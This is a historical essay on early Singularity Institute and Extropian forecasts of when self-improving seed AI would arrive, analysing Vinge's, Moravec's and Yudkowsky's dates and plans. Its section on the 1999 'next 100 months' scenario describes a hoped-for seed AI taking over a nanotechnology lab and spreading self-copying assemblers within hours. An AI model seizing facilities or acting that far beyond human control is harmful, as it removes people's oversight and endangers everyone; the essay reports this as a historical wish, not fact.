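# Early Singularity Institute forecasts of when seed AI would arrive, and how they fared

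## What was forecast, and by whom

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a small American non-profit whose founders set out in July 2000 to build a machine more intelligent than any human. Between about 1996 and 2005, the founders and the people who argued with them on two mailing lists gave dates for when such a machine would arrive. Many of the dates fell between 2005 and 2020. Most came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began publishing on the subject at 17. Some of his dates were predictions, while others were deadlines he set for himself or promises that depended on funding he did not yet have.

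### Seed AI and the Singularity

A seed AI is a program designed to redesign itself repeatedly until it surpasses human intelligence. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described a program "initially dumber than human" that improves its own design, then uses the added intelligence to improve the design again. LessWrong, the discussion site he started in 2009, credits him with the term, and its entry on seed AI adds that the program must rewrite its own source code without human intervention. Under that requirement, a program that helps human engineers build its successor faster would not fulfill a forecast of seed AI.

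In these writings, the Singularity is the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence. People have also used the word more loosely for any great acceleration in technology. Yudkowsky later complained on his website that it had a much narrower meaning when he and his colleagues founded the institute. He added that the kind of Singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the *Plan* he also defined the goal more strictly, as at least one transhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. A machine slightly cleverer than its makers would meet the first definition but could easily lack that power.

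Recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI's improvements to itself make it better at making further improvements, connects the two terms. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design a still better machine. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge added that each new generation of minds should take less time to arrive than the last.

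This made one date seem to settle all the others, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose the first round of improvement takes 18 months and every later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds last 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 36 months, however many there are. In general, if the first round takes a time T and each later round takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, the total stays below T/(1 − r), provided r is less than 1. Someone who believes that r is well below 1 therefore needs to forecast only the first seed AI. On that view, everything a superhuman mind could invent, including molecular nanotechnology (the proposed building of objects atom by atom with programmable machines), would follow shortly afterwards. Vinge wrote that "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the breakthrough, humanity would already be in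 the Posthuman era.

If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the date of the first seed AI is much less useful for predicting the rest. Nobody in the 1990s had measured r, because no self-improving AI existed. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) still treated the growth rate as an open problem. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns on cognitive investment, to make clear which historical observations counted against which view.

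The sum of halving intervals also has no starting point. In August 2001 a reader named Charles Hixson took the doubling times in one of Yudkowsky's essays, halved each in turn, and found that the curve went vertical in March 2004. In *Re: The Dazzle Effect*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that the curve was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that it would begin only once AI researchers of human ability were running on existing chips. Hixson wanted to know when that would happen, but he could not calculate it by halving intervals.

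### Vinge's range

The community's first forecast came from Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University. He presented his paper in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, and *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly different version that winter. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

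Vinge based his range on steady improvements in computer hardware. He reported that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. That means 2002 to 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range, though he did not claim to have derived it this way. One minority at the workshop thought the largest machines of 1992 were already within three orders of magnitude of the brain, while another suspected a gap of as much as ten orders of magnitude. Vinge conceded that if the second group was right, there might never be a Singularity, and hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s. He also expected the software to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", so self-aware machines would arrive some time after hardware parity.

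Vinge's range is wider in subject than a forecast of seed AI. He also listed computer networks that wake up, close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement as routes, and he thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing. The word "surprised" does not specify a probability. A person might be surprised by something he gave a 20% chance, or only by something he gave 2%, and the forecast would be judged quite differently in the two cases. The abstract in the symposium text, which survives as Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, makes another claim, that within thirty years people would have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence. This is weaker than claiming that they would have created it by 2023.

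In July 2010 Vinge returned to the question in a talk at a conference on applied AI. Friends kept asking him whether the Singularity was on schedule. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, replied that he still held to the 1993 dates and considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future. The word "non-catastrophic" allowed for a war or other disaster, an exception he had not stated alongside the original range. He otherwise had no reason to change the forecast, since the range had begun five years earlier and had twenty years left to run.

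### Yudkowsky, the lists and the institute

Yudkowsky entered the discussion on 18 November 1996 with a message to the Extropians list, a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to push human abilities and lifespans past their natural limits. The message, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), announced two web pages, the first of which urged readers to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. List members took the subject seriously enough to spend two weeks in September 1998 discussing Vinge's idea, with Vinge taking part. *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes contributions from the programmer Hal Finney, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, who was then 19.

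A second list, SL4, received its first message on 6 February 2000. The name stands for Shock Level Four, the highest level on a scale Yudkowsky had devised for how startling a view of the future is. Members discussed superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. Most of the informal forecasts from the period appeared on one of the two lists.

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000 with the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel). Until 2007, the institute's stated purpose on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant having benevolent goals. When the institute obtained its tax exemption in 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its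 long-term purpose was to implement the Singularity directly. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in January 2013.

The institute's founders were estimating how long their own work would take, whereas Vinge was watching a trend that, by his later count, involved hundreds of thousands of researchers, and he had no project of his own to finish. The founders knew their plan in far more detail than any outsider could, and they also had to persuade donors and programmers that it was worth joining.

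### Projections, targets and conditions

Planners and forecasters both give dates, but they can mean different things by the same year.

- If she says "the bridge will open in 2012", she is making a projection: a statement of when she expects an event to happen.
- If she says "we are aiming for 2010, because the ferry's licence runs out that year", she is naming a target date. She wants to finish by then, and may privately think 2012 more likely.
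- If she says "double my crew and it will open in 2009", she is making a conditional forecast, which holds only if the extra workers turn up.

An engineer's projection that a bridge will be finished by 2012 is easy to score, because by then the bridge either exists or doesn't. A missed target is weaker evidence against her judgement, but it is still evidence, because people don't usually aim for dates they believe are impossible. A forecast that the bridge will be finished by 2009 if the county pays for a larger crew is harder to score. If the county never pays, the bridge's absence in 2009 neither confirms nor refutes her forecast, so she could safely name any date if she knew the condition would fail. In that case, we can only judge her reasoning about crews and bridges.

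Yudkowsky insisted on the difference between a forecast and a target. In the *Plan* he wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future", and he described its 2010 date as a deadline for beating more destructive technologies. The distinction is not always clear in practice, however. Announcing the document on the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, wrote "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010", which makes the target conditional on starting soon.

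Yudkowsky also made plain projections. In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a reader of the Extropians list, remarked that the Singularity now seemed due in 2008, before he had paid off his mortgage. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) advised him to keep paying, since the range still went up to 2020. But he wrote that 2025 was "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity", and that Fehlinger could rely on it having happened by then. The reply sets no funding condition and doesn't describe a goal, so it can be judged right or wrong.

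### The state of the record

Sorting the statements requires knowing who wrote each one and when, but Yudkowsky revised his essays in place, so an essay's date doesn't reliably show when he wrote a given statement. He published *Staring into the Singularity* in 1996, but readers now find *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, dated 27 May 2001 (Yudkowsky, 2001). In the comments under *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a list on LessWrong, one reader wondered how an essay from 1996 could mention an institute founded in 2000. The earliest copy anyone in the thread reported finding already contained changes from 2000. A year or doubling time given in the essay may therefore come from 1996 or from any revision up to 2001, unless another document establishes its date.

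The *Plan* has a milder form of the same problem. Yudkowsky posted version 1.0 on 1 January 2000, but the copy on a mirror site is version 1.0.10, last modified on 25 April 2001, with a note at the top warning that much of the text had become obsolete since the institute's creation. The announcement on the Extropians list shows that the original included the 2010 target. It does not mention 2005, which Yudkowsky called preferable in the mirrored version, so this report relies on the revised copy for that remark. A third document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, went through at least three versions between 1998 and September 2000. According to Timelines Wiki, Yudkowsky rushed out one of them in time for a conference.

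Messages to the lists are better evidence. Each carries a sender and a time, and the sender could not quietly rewrite it afterwards, although many can now be read only in mirrors and archived copies. *Re: Anti-singularity spam* (Yudkowsky, 2006) is typical of the surviving SL4 messages. It has a header dated to the second, quotes a question about irresponsible predictions, and briskly answers that popular futurism was in too bad a state for Yudkowsky to repair. But people wrote such messages quickly and often from memory. When Fehlinger recounted how the date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008, he marked the first figure "IIRC" (if I recall correctly). Yudkowsky explained the shift without disputing any of the three numbers, which is decent support for 2035, though a dated text in which he gives that figure himself would be better.

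Yudkowsky's website tells visitors to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" who happens to share his name, and says he does not share that person's opinions. The notice covers the *Plan*, the reply to Fehlinger and every surviving version of *Staring into the Singularity*. Critics still treat these early texts as a track record, as *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* does. The notice does not cover what he and his colleagues wrote from 2002 onwards, although an earlier wording also left 2002 and 2003 in doubt.

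## 1996 to 1998: dates derived from computer speed

Two days before announcing *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky argued with Robin Hanson on the Extropians list about whether smarter minds would keep producing still smarter ones. Hanson thought the task might get harder so fast that each step would take longer than the last, and that people knew far too little to rule this out. Yudkowsky replied that computer power doubles every two years, and that once computers do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. Computer power therefore "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". The essay expanded on this argument, and he dated the Singularity by adding those few years to a forecast of computer hardware.

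### The four-year series

The intervals halve because the researchers are programs that run on the machines they design. If they start by thinking as well and as fast as human engineers, their first doubling takes the usual two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, and all but the first three doublings happen in the last six months.

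Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, called this the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, and quoted part of the essay. The extract starts with a slower scenario in which human-equivalent computers only add to the number of minds on the planet. Their power keeps doubling at the old rate, and within ten years humans are "a vanishing quantity". Yudkowsky thought this very pessimistic, because computer speed depends on the work of researchers, and some of the researchers would now be computers. He called even the four-year series fairly pessimistic, since it assumes that the machines' thinking improves only in speed.

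The series reaches infinity only if nothing but thinking takes time. Engineers also have to build factories, make chips and test them. If each doubling needed even one month of physical work, the total time would grow without limit. Twelve doublings a year would still multiply speed by about 4,000, but speed would never become infinite.

The argument also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, which Hanson had questioned. If each doubling takes d times as much research as the one before, and the researchers think twice as fast each time, then each interval is d/2 times as long as the last. With d = 1 the intervals halve, as Yudkowsky supposed. With d = 2 the extra speed only cancels the extra difficulty, and computers go on doubling every two years. Yudkowsky claimed that "recursive Moore's Law" could outrun any task, however it scaled up, but he got this result by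 holding the research per doubling fixed.

Human-level AI requires someone to write the programs, as well as fast computers. Hanson objected the next day that "Computer power does not equal smartness". Another list member replied that the scenario starts only once computers have roughly human intelligence, and that speed alone is enough from then on. That answer fixes the logic of the series but gives no basis for its starting date.

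In 1998 Hanson tried to check the argument against history. He doubted that doubling times had changed over the previous half century in proportion to the number of people designing hardware, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also didn't expect hardware to improve twice as fast if the number of designers doubled the following year. This is some evidence against a simple link between research effort and progress. It bears less directly on Yudkowsky's case, because one engineer working twice as fast doesn't have the trouble two engineers have in dividing up a job.

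Hal Finney's objection seems harder to answer. He pointed out that the existing doubling depended on ever-faster computers, so the feedback loop was already running and had so far produced ordinary exponential growth. Yudkowsky could reply that the engineers' brains had stayed at the same speed and were slowing the loop. Nobody in 1996 could test that reply because it concerned minds that did not exist.

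### Where the calendar year came from

The series gives the length of the explosion once it begins. To estimate when it would begin, Yudkowsky compared computers with the brain. On 28 November 1996, he posted a letter to the list, addressed to a technologist who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. In the letter, *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second and current computing power at 10^12, shortened the doubling time to eighteen months, and concluded that the Singularity would occur in "approximately 2025".

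He did not show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Computers had to become 100,000 times faster to match the brain, which takes between 16 and 17 doublings, or about 25 years at eighteen months each. That puts parity in late 2021. With eighteen-month doublings the series adds up to three years instead of four, so computing power goes to infinity in late 2024. Ordinary extrapolation of hardware speed accounts for 25 of the 28 years, and the recursive part of the argument, which is the part people remember, accounts for the other three.

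Hans Moravec had made the same kind of extrapolation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started with the retina, because scientists understood its computations better than those of any other part of the brain. He estimated how much computing the retina does, scaled this up to the whole brain, and arrived at about 10^13 operations per second. He then extended a graph of past computing power to project that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. The calculation gives a date only for the hardware, and only if the trend continued, though people often summarise it as a forecast that human-level AI would arrive in 2010.

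Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, drew on thirty years of work in computer vision to argue that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace as researchers' computers. On that view, predicting when AI will arrive does not require a separate forecast for software. He now expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s, which is compatible with the 2010 date for supercomputers because the same power reaches cheap machines later.

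Yudkowsky's estimate of the brain's processing speed was 10,000 times Moravec's. The table shows how his forecast date changes with each estimate and with each of the two doubling times he used in November 1996. It starts from his figure of 10^12 operations per second for that month.

| Brain, operations per second | Doubling time | Computers match the brain | Series reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
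| 10^17 (Yudkowsky) | 18 months | late 2021 | late 2024 |
| 10^17 (Yudkowsky) | 2 years | early 2030 | early 2034 |
| 10^13 (Moravec) | 18 months | late 2001 | late 2004 |
| 10^13 (Moravec) | 2 years | mid-2003 | mid-2007 |

The dates span almost thirty years, although every input comes from someone who took the method seriously. The rows that use Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed give dates earlier than his own forecast of 2010, because Yudkowsky's starting figure for 1996 hardware was well above Moravec's curve.

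Estimates from other list members implied a later date. Eugene Leitl wrote that an ordinary workstation was equivalent to about 100 neurons running in real time. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, so a workstation would need about 30 doublings to match it. At eighteen months per doubling, that would take until the early 2040s. Leitl himself gave no date, and he denied that steady doubling existed. He expected a jump when massively parallel machines became common, then a limit on what chipmakers could etch with light, then a wait for nanotechnology.

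### 2035, 2025 and 2021

Yudkowsky gave the year 2025 in the letter, and in the text that Hanson copied from the essay in September 1998, he wrote that computers would reach human equivalence "at around 2035". Later summaries often report that in 1996 he predicted a Singularity in 2021, but his surviving statements from 1996 and 1998 don't give that year.

Hanson's extract gives some support to Jim Fehlinger's uncertain memory that the date was once 2035. In the extract, however, 2035 is when hardware would catch up with the brain at the old rate of progress, and the four-year series would put the Singularity in about 2039. If Yudkowsky counted from 1996 with a two-year doubling time, he must have assumed a gap between computers and the brain about five times as wide as the one in his letter. The two-year doubling time matches his 16 November 1996 message to the list, so the passage may well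 date from the first version of the essay, but Hanson's copy proves only that it was there in 1998.

The year 2021 comes from a later version with a rewritten opening. Version 1.2.5, from May 2001, starts by asking what happens when "computer-based AIs are doing the research". In *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), the blogger Laurel Papworth copied out the text that follows that question. It gives the shrinking intervals, then an instruction to plug in current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, "and the numbers match in: 2021". Yudkowsky most likely added the sentence with the 2021 date between September 1998 and May 2001.

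Read literally, the sentence gives 2021 as the year in which computers match the brain, with the Singularity a few years later. The inputs of the 1996 letter also put parity in 2021, so 2021 and 2025 could be two parts of one forecast. But in the next line of the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that personally he would "like to do it sooner", and "it" can only be the Singularity, which suggests he was content to use 2021 as the date for both parity and the Singularity. Anyone scoring the forecast should at least not describe 2021 as a Singularity date from 1996.

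It is also unclear how much Yudkowsky believed the 2025 figure. In the letter, he called his own arguments "totally implausible". He explained that they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. At the end of November he proposed a standard introduction to the Singularity titled "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough", saying the year would "emphasize immediate importance". When a list member complained that the doubling argument was the easiest one to doubt, Yudkowsky answered in capitals that this was "memetic engineering" (designing an idea so that it spreads) and not philosophy. The member replied that the people most worth reaching were also the most likely to think about the claim, and that their doubts about it would count against everything else.

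The 2025 date follows from the inputs he listed, so he probably did not choose it for effect. It is still a rough projection, and he was using it to recruit.

### Guesses from other people

The 2025 date fell within Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, but not everyone on the list found it credible. Finney considered both AI and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) very uncertain within three decades. He wrote that people had been predicting breakthroughs in AI since the 1950s and that progress had been "almost non-existant". He was also sceptical that nanotechnology would succeed soon, and didn't think anyone could yet give an accurate timeline for it. He still found Yudkowsky's outline plausible as a big picture of human history.

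Some Extropians gave dates for other technologies. *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, links to a retrospective on 1995 estimates by seven of them, including the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo. The post's examples are indefinite lifespans and machines that eat asteroids and reproduce.

Mikhail Bukatin, whose pages are on Brandeis University's computer science server, gave a narrower range for the Singularity than Vinge and an earlier one than Yudkowsky. In *Futurist Thought and Singularity*, Bukatin (2010) recalled making a "gut-feeling estimate" around 1998 that technology would likely reach the level required for the Singularity between late 2010 and late 2014. He was writing on 25 December 2010, just as that period began, and decided to keep his estimate, although he remarked that people tend to push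 their predictions further into the future.

His defence in 2010 was mostly about software development, not processor speed. He thought existing computers were already powerful enough to run a general AI, if classical digital computers could run one at all. Small teams could now build software much faster by joining components written in different languages, and anyone could experiment with open-source machine-learning tools. He expected these trends to combine to produce programs that could write programs.

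In May 2020 he added that "Obviously, the singularity had not happened yet". He said that the decade had produced the deep-learning revolution but not artificial software engineers or artificial researchers. In December 2022, after a second revolution that he said began with GPT-3, he wrote that "we might be really, really close now".

Bukatin was unusually open about his record and left the old text in place above the corrections. But the estimate is hard to score, because the only source for it is his own recollection twelve years later, and it concerns the level of technology, not the event itself. One could argue that the world had the necessary technology in 2014 and merely failed to put the pieces together. Bukatin suggested something similar in 2020, when he wrote that "we just need to put already existing pieces together".

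### A design as well as a speed

Yudkowsky doubted from the start that people could write the software. On 2 December 1996, four days after the letter that gave the 2025 date, he wrote that faster computers "don't do any good if we can't program them", and that he didn't think an unenhanced human could design anything as complex as an AI architecture. He therefore ranked AI last on a list of four technologies to work on, and improving human intelligence first. If he was right, computers could match the brain in 2021 without there being any suitable software to run on them.

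By 1998 he had attempted such a design himself, in the first version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. A companion essay in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky 1998) summarises and quotes it. He began writing the essay to answer the philosopher Max More, who was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would quickly become superhuman.

His answer used three quantities. Power is the raw computing available to the AI, efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power, and intelligence is the result. A more intelligent program can improve its own code, which raises its efficiency and makes it more intelligent again. If each gain in intelligence produces too small a gain in efficiency, the AI stops improving. If each gain in intelligence leads to another at least as large, the AI has passed what he called the Transcend Point. This feedback runs through software,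 so it can work while power stays constant. The 1996 series needed new chips for every doubling, but the 1998 seed AI needed none until it was intelligent enough to improve the technology itself.

He expected the main obstacle to be architecture. A program that doesn't understand its own overall design can only tune the parts it already has, and he cited EURISKO, an earlier AI program that could improve its own rules but not program new domains. Once a seed AI understood its architecture, he thought, it would "go all the way", though he called this "just a guess". He also conceded that More could be right, since humans all operate at much the same level of intelligence and every mind might get stuck there. He replied that people don't wire their own brains, so the human case is weak evidence about a mind that can.

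With this model, he could no longer derive a date from hardware trends. A crude, almost unconscious seed AI might need a hundred times the power of the human brain. Or human programmers might be more efficient than the process that wires the brain, in which case a tenth of the brain's power could be enough, "perhaps running on the 'Net today, or on a single supercomputer in twenty years". These estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, or ten doublings, which would take 15 years at the faster of his two rates and 20 at the slower. Even with enough power, someone still had to find the right architecture, and there was no trend to extrapolate for that.

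He thought a seed AI might stay at the human level while computers doubled in power two or three more times, if intelligence, efficiency and power balanced in exactly the wrong way. He thought it would eventually get past that level, within ten years at most.

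## 1999 to mid-2000: a plan to build seed AI by 2010

Once the forecast depended on someone finding the right architecture, Yudkowsky could no longer derive a year from computer speed. During 1999 he began to work instead from a deadline, the development of molecular nanotechnology. He had come to believe that nanotechnology would probably kill most or all of humanity soon after someone developed it, and that a mind more intelligent than any human offered the best protection.

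### The race with nanotechnology

By 5 January 1999 Yudkowsky had told the Extropians list that nanotechnology was "a wild card" that could arrive at any time or never. He expected its first applications to be entirely destructive. He predicted that researchers at Zyvex or Foresight, two organisations working on the technology, would naively release what they knew, and that someone would then reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of tiny machines that make copies of themselves from whatever they touch. Billy Brown, another list member, assured him that the people at Foresight had thought hard about how to avoid this.

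In March, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the "most realistic estimate" for a seed AI reaching superhuman intelligence, but he expected war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. At the most optimistic, Elisson, the seed AI he had described in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, might succeed in 2006, but the war might come as early as 2003. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. The wording is reliable because two list members quoted him within days, den Otter on 25 March and Lyle Burkhead, who quoted the same four dates, on 29 March.

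AI arrives after nanotechnology in both pairs of dates, by at least five years in the realistic pair and by three in the extreme one. Humanity survives only if AI comes early and nanotechnology comes late. He did not explain how he got from these dates to 30%.

The 2020 figure is an ordinary projection. Yudkowsky attached no funding condition to it, and he plainly hoped to beat it. It may have come from an estimate he gave Burkhead in a message of 5 April. He wrote that if he did not believe he could do it himself, he would say that the AI researchers Douglas Hofstadter and Douglas Lenat had another twenty years of work ahead of them, and that almost everyone else was hopeless. Twenty years from then is 2019. He didn't connect the two figures, and the match may be a coincidence. But that origin would fit the March wording, in which 2020 is the date for "a seed AI" and 2006 is the date for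 his own project.

In the same message he insisted that self-improvement had to run away. Otherwise, he wrote, even human-level AI would take "eight centuries of programming". He was probably exaggerating, but the remark shows how much he was relying on runaway self-improvement, without which his dates would be wrong by far more than a decade.

Den Otter disputed the deadline. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated the danger of nanotechnology, which he called fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, and underestimated the danger of superhuman minds. He wanted to leave for Mars, continue uploading research there, and delay the Singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, until he could become superhuman himself. Yudkowsky had already estimated that a human could not become the first superhuman mind before 2025, and that 2040 was more realistic. He reasoned that the process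 needed nanotechnology far more advanced than one person would need to destroy the world.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that den Otter's plan failed even on selfish grounds. If only one human could ever become superhuman, den Otter's chance of being that human was at most one in a hundred, and every year of delay made a war that killed everyone more likely. Yudkowsky concluded that den Otter should want an AI built "as fast as possible", almost regardless of the odds that it would be hostile. The argument depends on the nanotechnology deadline, because without it den Otter could much more safely wait for better evidence about whether AI would be friendly.

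### A wish for January 2008

The next date Yudkowsky gave was a specific day. He posted *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) on 18 October 1999, with what he called "*My* hoped-for timeline". It begins, "1999-2007: Nothing much happens."

In the story, the Singularity Institute (which did not yet exist) has persuaded the world to donate its spare computing power to a charity on the eighth of every month. On 5 July 2007 the institute asks to use the January 2008 day. On 6 July it announces that it is testing an AI, in a press release full of technical jargon that never mentions the Singularity. An opposing group issues its usual denunciation, and the press barely reacts because the debate has gone stale. The seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008, and at 9 a.m. Eastern time it gets past some earlier bottleneck and begins to rewrite itself wholesale. An hour later it takes over a small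 nanotechnology lab in the institute's basement. By 11 a.m. an assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom, is copying itself through the atmosphere, and at 2 p.m. the Singularity occurs worldwide.

The year probably came more from the subject line than from any calculation. A hundred months from 18 October 1999 is 18 February 2008, about six weeks after the day in the story. Yudkowsky signed off with "*That's* the way we ought to run things", so he was describing how he would like events to go. As a forecast, the story contains almost nothing about AI, because little happens in it during the eight years when somebody has to build the program.

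In the scenario, he allowed only five hours between a working seed AI and the end of the story, most of it for manufacturing.

### From Flare to Elisson

By October he had been working for months on the part the scenario left out. He dated the idea for *The Plan to Singularity* to the early hours of 28 April 1999, when he realised that a programming language he had been designing could lead to a self-improving compiler, and that the compiler could lead to a Singularity. He already had a design for the last stage, so he worked backwards from it until he reached something programmers could start on.

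Most of the published Plan's fourteen stages belong to one of two lines, a programming language called Flare and an AI architecture called Aicore, which converge as the Plan goes on. Yudkowsky doubted that any private team could work fast enough to finish by 2010. He wanted an industry that grew as the Web had, with volunteers building the core as open-source software and companies building products on top. Each early stage therefore had to be useful to people who had never heard of the Singularity.

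The plan began with Flare, a programming language whose programs and data would be written in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information with a tag. Because anyone can add tags, programmers (and later AIs) could annotate any part of a program with facts about it for other software to use. Flare Zero, the first release, would provide perhaps half to four fifths of the intended functions, and Flare One would be the complete language. Yudkowsky had over half a megabyte of notes but no finished design, and he confessed to "the sin of aggravated vaporware", meaning that he was promoting software that did not exist.

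The first AI did not strictly need Flare, because he could write it in Python, an existing language. He put Flare first because it was a conventional project that he could hand to another programmer. An early success would also bring users, contacts and credibility, whereas an AI would take a great deal of work before it did anything.

Aicore would be an AI assembled from "domdules", short for domain modules. A domdule would let the AI represent the things in a field, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts relate to a goal, and invent designs that achieve it. A company might write one for cash flow. The AI would already have general skills, so if it had learned to look for anomalies elsewhere, it could look for them in the company's accounts after a little experience.

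The field he cared about most was source code. Humans have a visual cortex but nothing similar for programs, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter. An AI that could perceive code directly would make software cheaper to write and debug, which would give businesses a reason to pay for it. The AI would also understand the code it was made of.

Yudkowsky named Aicore One "Chrystalyn" because it would be "crystalline": programmers would write its functions by hand, and each function would have a meaning that a person could see immediately. It would improve itself about as much as Lenat's program EURISKO had, but it could not redesign itself or learn a new field on its own. In April, Burkhead had advised him to run the project as a business and make every step profitable. Yudkowsky agreed that this was the wisest way to raise money, but answered that a limited AI would inevitably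 fail unless he abandoned Elisson's design and wrote a "crystal intelligence", which he did not want to spend his life supporting. He had changed his mind by the time of the Plan, which starts with a crystal intelligence and relies on volunteers and companies to support it.

Aicore Two, a rewrite in Flare, would add a "Planetary AI Pool" through which AIs everywhere could share what they had learned. For example, one person's word processor might find a useful shortcut that another's could download. Yudkowsky wondered whether the pool would collect all the easy improvements in the first two days and produce nothing interesting afterwards. Hanson had earlier asked whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and Yudkowsky was now asking the same question about his own plan.

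The next step was the self-optimizing compiler, an idea he credited to Dan Clemmensen. An ordinary compiler translates human-written code into machine instructions. This one would be an AI that read and wrote both with equal ease, so it could take any program, work out its logic and write a faster version. The AI is also a program, so it could do the same to itself. He called this "a long, slow, extended step" that would probably not be complete until after Aicore Two.

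He did not expect the compiler to trigger the Singularity. A program that optimizes itself ends up as a very efficient version of the same design, and he thought that inventing a new design took a "fundamental spark of creativity". Aicore Three would go further by learning how its modules fitted together, which people had to specify until then, but he guessed that it would still lack that spark.

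In the Elisson project, programmers would take the best Aicore available and explain all of it to the AI, from the low-level code to the reasons behind the architecture, in a form that the AI could understand and change. They would give it "better thinking" as a goal and let it judge designs for a mind by how well they served that goal. Yudkowsky expected this to be the deepest research project humanity would ever face. He planned for it to start as soon as the resources existed, probably around Aicore Two, and run alongside the later stages.

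The final stage would begin when Elisson showed flashes of intelligence and then reached the limits of its hardware. The institute might already own a fast enough computer, or it might rent one for a few days for a couple of million dollars. If no such computer existed, the researchers would keep working until somebody built one. Yudkowsky gave no limit for how long that might take.

After that, Yudkowsky expected events to move quickly. He thought it very unlikely that Elisson would stop at the human level. Once past it, the AI would need about two days, or at most two weeks, to develop full molecular nanotechnology. This was slower than in the October scenario, but the ending was much the same, including the basement lab. He had dropped the idea of running the AI across the Internet on donated computing power, because it gave the public and the government too obvious a target.

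### Four years of estimates and six left over

The development schedule opens with a warning that all its times are "wild guesses that can extend into indeterminate amounts of time". He added that they might also turn out too long, but that this was less likely. Mock legal notices follow, several in the syntax of programming languages. Shortly afterward, he wrote that it is "utterly impossible to estimate development times in true research projects".

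He then estimated them, counting from when he would hand Flare to another programmer, either in person or after spending about a month writing up the design.

| Milestone | Time after handing over Flare |
|---|---|
| Open-source release of Flare Zero | 6 to 12 months |
| Complete design for Aicore One | 6 to 12 months |
| Flare stable enough for AI development | 1 to 2 years |
| Flare has many users and a lasting community | 1 to 3 years |
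| Aicore One "does something cool" | 2 to 3 years |
| First version of Aicore One fit for business | about a year after that |
| Substantial user base for Aicore One | no sooner than 4 years |
| Everything else | 6 more years |

The estimates for the first four years are detailed enough that an outsider could dispute each one separately. For example, he estimated that designing Aicore One would take a month or two to think the concepts through, another month or two to make the architecture concrete, probably a month or two to write a skeleton program called SimpleMind, and then some weeks or months to rewrite everything using what he had learned from SimpleMind. These steps add up to between four and nine months, but he allowed six to twelve because he expected to be helping to run the institute at the same time.

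The last row is different because he gave no steps or durations for it. He wrote that if companies were rushing into AI by the end of the fourth year, "it should be possible to do the rest of the work in six". He thought schedules beyond Flare Zero and Aicore One would be "pointless and unrealistic", since he would have to revise them completely anyway. That is a sensible attitude to planning, but it leaves the six-year estimate unsupported. He presumably chose six because four years from the start of 2000 is 2004, which left six years until the 2010 deadline.

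Only the first two of the fourteen stages had estimates. The other twelve included the compiler, Aicore Three and Elisson, the stages nobody knew how to build. Two of the twelve were optional. He did not rely on the one in which chipmakers would redesign their processors to suit the new compiler, and he thought the other, AI in every program, might be nearly as dangerous as nanotechnology.

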